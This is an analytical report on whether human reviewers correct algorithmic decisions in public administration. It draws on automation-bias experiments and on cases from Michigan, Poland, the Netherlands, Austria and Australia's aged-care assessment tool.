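In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured both accuracy and bias. They asked 554 American online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss their trial if released. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from 500 real cases with known outcomes. For 304 of the participants, the profiles also included a risk score from a model about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

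Participants gave a probability and earned more the closer it came to the actual outcome. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and an answer of 50% always scored 0.75. A false positive was a prediction of high risk for someone who did not break the terms of release.

| Who made the prediction | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
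| Risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The risk score made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it. The task was very hard. About 30% of the released defendants in the full dataset broke the terms, so someone who ignored the profiles and always answered 30% would have scored about 0.79 if the 500 cases were typical. The experiment shows how people use a weak predictor, which may differ from how they use a program that is right 95% of the time.

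Participants could not tell how accurate the advice was. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants each of them assessed, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to do.

Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the prediction people made without it, it influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen traced these departures to facts such as earlier convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and which the model had already counted. An official who does not know what went into a score can easily make the same mistake of counting a fact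 twice.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

A 2024 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who make similar decisions at work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

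Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 used a "generic" model that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans to a somewhat lesser degree. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. They had favoured women when they had no advice, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic model. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

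Yet they did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a system's advice, and not automation bias. This disagreement did not stop the biased model from changing who was chosen. Disagreement protects people only if reviewers disagree with the wrong results, so frequent disagreement in an agency's records does not show that reviewers are catching them, though it might suggest that they are thinking for themselves.

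The paper concludes that professionals overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred. Its analysis only partly supports this, because personal preferences affected choices about as much when people had no AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

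### Advice that fits what people already think

Three Dutch experiments published together in 2023 tested automation bias more directly. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

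The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also showed selective agreement, meaning that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but this time no selective agreement either. They suggested that the officials were on their guard after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a discriminatory risk model. If so, the result may not last once memories of the scandal fade.

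These experiments compare trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. Participants could have followed both too readily, so the results do not show that they resisted wrong advice. For a benefits office, how many wrong results reviewers accept matters more than whether they would have accepted the same results from a colleague.

*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to send patrols. The officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

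These officers would probably reject a wrong recommendation if their own instinct was right, but they would also reject a correct one that contradicted a prejudice. A reviewer who readily accepts decisions that match his expectations can also miss errors in them. If Jonas expects claimants to understate their income, he will question the program's grants more than its refusals, and Ana's refusal will look right to him.

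### When people improve on the system

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

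The average combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment with AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% accurate with the AI, so they added four more errors per 100 reviews than they removed from the AI's answers. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the AI. Because the AI got 27% of the pictures wrong and only 10% of the final answers were wrong, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

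If that is right, an agency should find out how well its officials decide on their own before asking them to review the system's decisions. As systems improve, officials will outperform them on fewer tasks, unless the officials can contribute something the systems lack.

People might add facts that the system lacks, but the two experiments, on risk scores and on job or loan applicants, hardly tested this. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to information that the professionals would also see. Nobody could request a document or phone an applicant. Participants had to outperform a model with much the same facts it had, which is harder than using a payslip to discover that a recorded income is out of date.

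Suppose reviewers with payslips caught 80% of the program's 5,000 errors and wrongly changed 0.5% of its 95,000 correct results. They would leave 1,000 errors and introduce 475, for a total of 1,475. These figures are invented, and an experiment would have to test whether busy officials ask for the payslip and trust it over the result on the screen.

People may also contribute judgement that software lacks. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) examined language tools for child welfare workers. The tools could help workers notice gaps in their work by signalling how a case was progressing, but they missed developments that required trained social work judgement. Workers would have wanted help with exactly those cases. This suggests that an agency should not rely on such tools to decide which families need a social worker's attention, but the study did not measure how well social workers would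 have done on their own.

In a recent randomised experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult multiple-choice questions like those their clients might ask. Without help, they got 49% right. Chatbot suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. The caseworkers therefore answered roughly a fifth of the questions wrongly even though the chatbot had suggested the right answer. In the formula's terms, their false override rate was high, and the chatbot made few errors that they could catch to offset this.

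Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which appears to describe the same project, reports an average accuracy improvement of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. It also covers a 14-week pilot in which caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline. These caseworkers advise people on benefits and do not decide claims, so the results show more about how well staff use good advice than about whether they would stop a wrongful refusal.

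People and software can also do separate parts of a task, as under Finland's law when an official settles the points that need judgement and a program applies the rule. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis divided the work in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

### From online panels to officials

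Many of these experiments used students or online workers. According to *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), such participants do not represent experts, and they usually make predictions where an official would make decisions. A judge who accepts that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing trial must still decide whether that justifies jail. Green and Chen (2020) studied such decisions for pretrial release and government loans in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

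Experiments with online workers may also overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it under those conditions had much weaker evidence. Online workers paid per task have a reason to hurry, but so does a caseworker with 60 files a day. Experts may also take more care in an experiment than at the office.

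However, expertise does not guarantee better results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between types of participants. Real officials' overrides can also do harm. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites evidence that judges often overrule risk scores to defendants' disadvantage.

Experiments may also underestimate officials because they seldom let people learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers included feedback on the right answers.

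With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better, by 0.12, than whichever of the two did better alone. Without it, they did 0.17 worse. When the AI explained its advice, they did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. People may need to see where an explanation led them wrong before they can use explanations well. But the estimates with feedback are uncertain, and none of the studies varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of the algorithm.

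Benefits officials may get less feedback than participants in these experiments. If Jonas confirms a wrong refusal and Ana does not object, he will never learn of the mistake. An office could tell reviewers the outcome of every objection, but they would still not learn of mistakes that nobody objected to.

### What each view can take from the experiments

Regulators who believe in well-organised review can point out that most of these experiments lacked the conditions they call for, such as outside information and feedback. The results from Dutch civil servants also give them some reason to think that officials do not necessarily defer to a machine more than to an expert. But they still lack an experiment in which trained officials with enough time and authority reviewed real types of claims, and researchers reported both the catch rate and the false override rate. The Joint Research Centre's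 results also suggest that warning reviewers about a system's bias is not enough.

Those results give critics strong evidence against assuming by default that a human reviewer is a safeguard. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This supports Green's demand that agencies test human review before relying on it. But the experiments offer weaker support for having officials work without algorithms, because people with AI usually did better than people alone. Several failures also came from people ignoring good advice, which critics who focus on rubber-stamping tend to discuss less.

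Supporters of full automation can cite the loss of accuracy when people change the results of a better system, but they would first have to show that the program is better, using a reliable record of the right answers. A program that copies incomes from the tax register will look perfect in a test that treats the register as correct, even where the register is wrong. Their preferred safeguard, review on request, lets people who object give the reviewer new evidence. These experiments did not examine that advantage.

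Accuracy experiments cannot refute the argument that a machine's decision violates human dignity, but they are more relevant to people who want a ban because they expect officials to make better decisions. In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, and a ban that permits decision support would produce the same arrangement. Such a ban is most likely to improve decisions where the official can find information the program lacks, or where the law requires a judgement the program cannot make.

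## What agency records show about officials overruling systems

Experiments leave out much of what shapes an official's work, including real claimants, quotas and managers. Agency records could show the effect of these factors, but they are incomplete. The four systems below, from Michigan, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria, are among the better documented. In each, an official could in principle change the result, at least in some cases.

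### Michigan: fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS issued fraud findings without any human check from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases dating back as far as 2007. Some innocent people had to pay fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

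The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in roughly that period. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state re-examined some of them and found the system had been wrong 93% of the time. Dale (2023), the agency's director, gave the same error rate in a letter that also described the system's $78 million replacement.

The 93% comes from cases that the computer decided alone. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but that also had some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these, upholding 7,582 fraud findings and overturning 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some accounts give 44% for this group, which could be the final figure. The agency was only about halfway through,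 and overturning about 40% of the remaining cases would have brought the overall rate to 44%.

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the review does not show that staff halved the error rate. For example, staff may have become involved mainly when a claimant had replied to the agency's questions, and those files would have contained more evidence. The review also seems to have covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so it would have left out any accusation that staff dropped.

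Because of these gaps, the published figures can't show whether staff caught most of the program's errors or none of them. If the program was wrong in 93 of every 100 cases it passed to staff, they would have had to drop about 87 of the 93 false accusations, and keep all seven sound ones, to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 47.5%. If the program was wrong in only 47.5% of the cases it passed on, staff may not have caught a single error.

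Whichever is closer to the truth, staff let through thousands of false accusations. Most came from averaging people's quarterly wages, which the agency had originally done in 72% of the reversals. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, his pay comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming. An official who looked only at the average would have no reason to doubt the accusation, but could clear him by asking the employer for weekly pay records.

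The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make the findings instead. But according to FOX 17, the state's auditor found in 2016 that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. People who don't know why they were accused can hardly send an official the evidence that would disprove the accusation.

### Poland: profiles that clerks rarely changed

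From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how front-line workers profiled every unemployed person in the country after a computer-based interview. Each question had a fixed set of answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. An algorithm turned the answers into a score, which determined the profile and the kinds of help a person could apply for. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

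Clerks could change a profile, but the rules made this difficult, and they reportedly did so in well under 1% of cases. HIIG found that the mechanism confused both clerks and the unemployed.

Unemployed people had even less influence. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they could not challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person intervene. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, also concludes that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal and excluded many of them from employment programmes. Because there were no appeals, agencies could not use the number that succeeded as evidence of errors.

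People may also have influenced the result more often than the rate of changes shows. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, and had to go to court for some of the details. AlgorithmWatch reports that after the foundation published them, some unemployed people used the rules to get the profile they wanted. A clerk who knew the rules could also have helped someone by suggesting a different answer. The system would then have produced the new profile itself, and nobody would have recorded an override.

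It is hard even to define a wrong profile, because nobody can look up a person's true employment potential the way they can check whether an income is above a limit. A researcher could check whether people in each profile later found work, but that would also have depended on what help they received. The Polish government eventually decided to scrap the system.

### The Netherlands: reviewers without reasons

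The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to examine. The officials reportedly received no explanation of why the model had flagged a case. An official in that position cannot tell whether the reason was the family's income, its childcare provider or something irrelevant. The official then has to search the whole file, and may take any missing signature as confirmation that the model was right. The official also cannot correct a faulty reason without knowing what it was.

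The advice that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) issued in October 2024 would rule this out. The AP said a review is meaningful only if the official knows how the automated selection works and understands how it shapes the final decision. It also warned that automatically storing a risk selection, or sharing it for other purposes, without meaningful review will often be a significant effect in itself, and that the agency would then need a specific law to allow it. An official might clear a family of suspicion in one case while the old score still counted against the family elsewhere.

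In 2025 the AP raised three serious concerns about the tax authority's current selection tools. It questioned whether the authority could show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and found that the authority did not regularly check for discrimination. It was also concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority could not yet show that it did.

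That last finding may cover both officials who didn't review the selection properly and officials who did but left no evidence. The difference matters a lot to the person affected, but an outsider can't tell which happened if the file contains only a name and a confirmation. The AP's finding therefore doesn't show how often officials wrongly followed the tools.

Mur (2025), writing for the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) in August 2025, asked the tax authority for a plan to meet several conditions. One was that nobody should face significant consequences from being selected as a risk until a person had meaningfully intervened. The AP also wanted people to be able to find out about the selection. In September the government accepted the AP's concern that there must be enough information to show that the tools comply with the law.

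The tax authority delivered its plan on time, on 1 December 2025, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). Under the plan, teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise will test each tool and the process around it, including the human intervention. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the tax authority wants to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and will repair any faults after that. Until then, officials may be working with tools that the tax authority already knows it cannot fully justify.

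### Austria: whether the adviser or the score decided

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, tested a scoring system called AMAS and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021. The system estimated each jobseeker's chances of working from characteristics such as age, sex, education, health, care duties and work history. People with at least a 66% chance of working for three of the next seven months went into the "high" group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working for six of the next 24 months went into the "low" group. Everyone else was "medium", and the AMS meant to concentrate its resources on them.

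The training slides *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020) show that advisers saw both probabilities and the resulting group on screen. For most clients, they also saw a short text naming the most striking features of the client's record, though the slides include a warning that these features had not caused the classification. About 30% of clients had no such text because the AMS lacked complete data on their employment history.

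One example in the slides is a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been unemployed for nine to twelve months. The system gave him a 25% short-term chance and a 36% long-term chance, which put him in the "medium" group. It put everyone with a higher school certificate or a university degree in the same education category, and it had no data on motivation, debts or housing. An adviser could ask about all of these, enter a different group in a separate field and give reasons.

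The AMS treated upward and downward corrections differently. Before an adviser could move someone into the low group, staff had to carry out an extra check of the person's prospects, and its result could override the adviser's view. The slides also state that the AMS's targets for 2020 counted only the groups assigned by the computer. If an adviser had moved the engineer into another group, the support he could get would have changed, but the office's performance figures would still have counted him in his original group.

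It is unclear how long advisers would have had for each client. Austria's data protection authority feared that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the scores routinely.

The AMS did publish accuracy figures. In the letter *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), its chairman wrote that at least 80% of predictions for the high group and 85% for the low group came true. The AMS had set the thresholds to reach these rates. It gave no accuracy figure for the medium group, because placement in that group was not a prediction. The AMS also found that advisers who knew the cases agreed with three out of four pilot scores. The chairman did not say whether the advisers had seen the scores first.

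That comparison does not measure how often advisers overrode the system in daily work. Kocher (2021), then labour minister, explained in *Einsatz des AMS-Algorithmus* that the AMS had planned to evaluate the system only once it was in use across the country, which never happened. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. A federal administrative court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that advisers made the final decision.

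Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment on 21 December 2023 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*). It applied the SCHUFA ruling, under which a score can itself be the decision if it plays a determining role. The score could therefore count as the decision even though advisers had the final say, because the separation between score and decision might be purely formal. The court accepted that guidelines and training might stop advisers from adopting scores without question, but the score could still mainly determine someone's group.

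The Supreme Administrative Court did not decide whether this was true. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered, or how much weight they gave it. It added that if AMAS did make automated decisions, no provision in the law governing the AMS would authorise them.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS again, finding that the advisers had real authority to decide, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives more of the reasoning. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their assessment differed. The system could not overwrite their corrections, and the AMS could monitor those corrections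 to spot advisers who accepted every score.

These safeguards are good and resemble what Europe's data protection regulators recommend, but they mostly concern how the AMS designed and supervised the process. The court saw no sign that advisers would let the score decide, yet AMAS had never been mandatory nationwide, so nobody could know how often busy advisers would have departed from its score. The ruling shows that an agency can persuade a court with instructions, training and monitoring, without figures from routine use.

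Eurofound noted that the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, but the AMS will not bring AMAS back. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete the system and its data in 2020, and that AMS head Johannes Kopf said too much time had passed.

### How to read an override rate

None of the four systems has both a reliable override rate and a reliable error rate:

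| System | How often officials overruled it | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, computer alone | No official took part | 93% of the fraud findings reviewed |
| Michigan, some staff involvement | Unknown | Unknown before staff stepped in; 47.5% of the resulting findings reviewed by May 2017 |
| Poland | Reportedly well under 1% of cases | Unknown |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Unknown | Unknown |
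| Austria | Unknown in routine use; advisers disagreed with one in four pilot scores | At most 20% of "high" and 15% of "low" predictions |

An override rate mixes together good and bad corrections. With e as the system's error rate, d as the reviewers' catch rate and f as their false override rate, it is:

ed + (1 − e)f

The first part counts wrong results that reviewers correct, and the second counts right results that they spoil. Very different offices can arrive at the same total. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases and override 100 of them, or 1%:

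| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the system | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong results that reviewers correct | 80 | 80 |
| Right results that reviewers spoil | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,940 |

Office A has an accurate system and attentive reviewers, while Office B's reviewers miss nearly all of their system's errors. Even an audit of the overrides would not show this difference, because each office has 100 overrides and 80 of them are right.

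To tell them apart, someone has to re-examine files that reviewers confirmed. An auditor who checked 400 of these files, chosen at random, against independent evidence such as payslips would expect to find about one wrong decision in Office A and about 78 in Office B. Checking 400 files would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each. The evidence has to be independent because an auditor in Michigan who compared the fraud findings with the same averaged wages would have found nothing wrong with most of them.

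A low override rate is much more informative once an office knows its system's error rate, because reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of decisions they override. If Polish clerks changed 1% of profiles, they corrected at most a tenth of the wrong ones if 10% of profiles were wrong, but they might have corrected them all if only 1% were wrong.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 20 wrong, and advisers reverse 25 of them. These figures are close to the Austrian ones, although AMAS had three groups rather than two. The reversals could leave as few as 5 predictions wrong, if they include all 20 errors, or as many as 45, if they include none.

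Agencies can learn more from override rates by calculating them separately for each type of decision and each official. A single rate for the whole office can hide a group of decisions that nobody really reviews, such as the refusals that Jonas confirms in a minute each. If an office assigns files at random and one official changes 8% of several thousand results while a colleague changes none, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes. Time records are useful mainly for showing that a proper review did not happen. An official who confirms a refusal in 20 seconds has not studied a payslip, but one who keeps the file open for ten minutes may have spent the time on something else.

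An agency can also check how its reviewers handled a fault that it has since discovered. In Michigan, reviewers who were checking weekly pay would have rejected accusations based on averaged wages far more often than other accusations. If an agency's logs show no such difference, its reviewers probably weren't checking the fact that mattered. This test works only for faults that someone has found, whereas planted test cases can measure how often reviewers catch errors that the agency chooses in advance.

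Courts may need a different figure from managers, who want to know whether reviewers catch errors. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a court asks whether the score plays a determining role. Even a highly accurate score could play that role, so a court could not settle the question from the auditor's 400 files.

An agency could measure the score's influence by having officials assess a random set of cases without seeing it, then comparing their answers with the system's. Suppose they disagree with the system in 25% of those cases but override only 1% of similar results when they can see the score. The score is then changing many of their decisions, for better or worse. The agency doesn't need to know the right answers to make this comparison, so it would also work for judgements like employment potential, which can't be checked against records such as payslips.

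## Australian decisions that officials could not or did not correct

In Michigan, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria, officials could change at least some of the systems' results. Since November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care have had no legal power to change the level of funding that an algorithm sets. By contrast, Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion in 2022 over whether job seekers should lose their payments, but a computer system kept cancelling payments without involving officials.

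Both cases followed Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Like Michigan's fraud program, it relied on averaged income. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes two of its recommendations on automated decisions. One was to give people a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and access to the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit the decisions.

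### How the tool sets a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire whose answers are fed into two algorithms. A trained assessor visits or phones an older person, asks about their health and daily life, and uses any of 11 clinical tests that are relevant. The assessment can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. One algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels under Support at Home, the national home care programme, and the other sets their priority in the queue. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision.

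The funding algorithm takes into account what people can do for themselves, how well their current help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate their care. It weighs these factors with regression equations, which are formulas that analysts fit to data from past cases. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based. The algorithm does not revise its own rules as it runs.

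Suppose an assessor visits Ruth, who is 84 and struggles to wash and dress. Her daughter helps her every morning but will move to another city in six weeks. The form records Ruth's current help, and the assessor describes the move in a free-text box. The tool places Ruth at level 3, but the assessor thinks she will need level 5 once her daughter has gone.

*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials confirmed at a Senate hearing that the algorithm does not use what assessors write in free-text boxes. They said the notes help the assessor write Ruth's support plan, which sets out how she could use her funding. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Julia Atkinson, a health department official, answered that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately. People therefore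 control the facts entered into the tool, but not how much each fact counts.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance also said assessors would be able to override it. But officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

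The legal obstacle is in the Aged Care Act 2024, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Blackwood (2025), in *Dot points on override*, an email from the head of the department's assessment branch, explained that delegates decide funding levels under section 78. They must follow criteria, methods or procedures that the Aged Care Rules prescribe. Section 81-10 of those rules sets the criteria for each level, and the department reads it as ruling out any ongoing level other than the one the tool produces. On that reading, the funding level is a bound decision once the assessor has entered the answers.

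Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that section 81-10 doesn't mention overriding assessments. That omission probably doesn't help assessors, because when an Act tells officials to decide by prescribed criteria, they need a provision that allows them to depart from those criteria. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no such authority. Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinised the Rules, said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool.

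The department told assessment organisations about the limits on the day before the Act took effect. In talking points released with Blackwood's email, it said that assessors could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. The override function stayed in the software, with a prompt for a reason, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations as part of managing their contracts. An assessor who wanted to move Ruth from level 3 to level 5 might therefore have been able to use the function without having the authority to do so.

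Earlier trials had not established whether the tool could work without a human decision-maker. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments over three months. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed whether these data were good enough to build a classification system, but did not review the algorithm itself. It assessed the data mainly for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions, and did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine funding. The final algorithm was not trialled before its launch, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026).

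### The case for consistency

The department argues that the old system was unfair because it gave assessors so much discretion. Greg Pugh, who runs its home support division, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs often received very different amounts of help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approved packages were at level four, the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. He also said that people had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, partly because some had received more than they needed.

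These figures suggest, but don't prove, that assessors were inconsistent. A region with frailer residents should have more people at the highest level, and some people may have left money unspent because they couldn't find a care worker. The concern is still reasonable, since American judges have differed widely over disability benefits.

The limited budget makes inconsistency more serious, because money given to one person is not available to another. Suppose A$100 million pays for 5,000 people at an average of A$20,000. If assessors raise the funding of one person in five by A$5,000, the average becomes A$21,000 and the same money covers about 4,760 people. Around 240 others, whom those assessors never meet, have to wait.

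That calculation doesn't show that the increases are wrong. If the tool underestimated the needs of the 1,000 people who receive them, the government was funding the 240 extra places by giving those 1,000 people too little care. The budget argument supports limiting overrides only if many of them would be mistaken, or if the government would rather give more people less help each. Parliament could choose the latter openly by lowering the amount for each level.

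Treating like cases alike also depends on the form recording the differences that matter. On the form, Ruth looks the same as a woman whose daughter will stay, so the tool gives them the same level. The department defends the tool by saying that assessors use clinical judgement when they fill in the form, and that the tool depends on the quality of what they enter. But assessors' answers can then bring back some of the old inconsistency. They conduct about 24% of assessments by phone, where they can't watch someone try to get out of a chair.

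An assessor who disagrees with the tool might also change its result by recording Ruth's difficulty with washing as worse than it is. As with the Polish profiles, the records would show no override. If only some assessors did this, people with the same needs would again receive different help.

The clinical tests can also introduce errors. *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, an Aged Care Insite article, points out that the error rates of the 11 measures compound when assessors use them together. If an assessor uses four tests, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong result, the chance of at least one wrong result is about 19%. Not every wrong result would change someone's funding level, so the 19% is not an estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

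Motor neurone disease can progress quickly, but according to Liao the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. This could correct the error for all of them without relying on each assessor to notice it, but this kind of fix helps only people with conditions that officials have already identified as a problem.

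### Requests for review

Someone who disagrees with their funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Between November 2025 and early June 2026, the department received 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao gives the results of the 606 it had finalised:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
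| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 132 of the 606 cases (22%), or 59% of the 224 cases in which it either changed or affirmed the decision. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, so neither figure measures the tool's error rate. A reviewer presumably has to apply the same rules as the delegate. If so, many of the 132 changes may have corrected the assessor's entries, and a review could not help someone whose answers were right but whose level was still too low.

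The government has cited the low rate of requests as evidence that the tool works. If assessments have continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of them led to a request in those seven months. But HelloCare reports that others in the sector think the low rate may instead show how difficult and unfamiliar the process is for older people and their families.

### The override bill and the Ombudsman's report

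Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the override. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let assessors overturn the tool's result if they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to have a backdated reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens had sponsored it with Pocock and the opposition Coalition.

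Labor governs with a majority in the House of Representatives. In August it moved to shut down debate on the bill there, as Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reported. Labor senator Anita Green argued that a broad discretion to override would risk undermining fairness and slow down access to care. The opposition said older people needed the change immediately. The bill had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman said assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's results.

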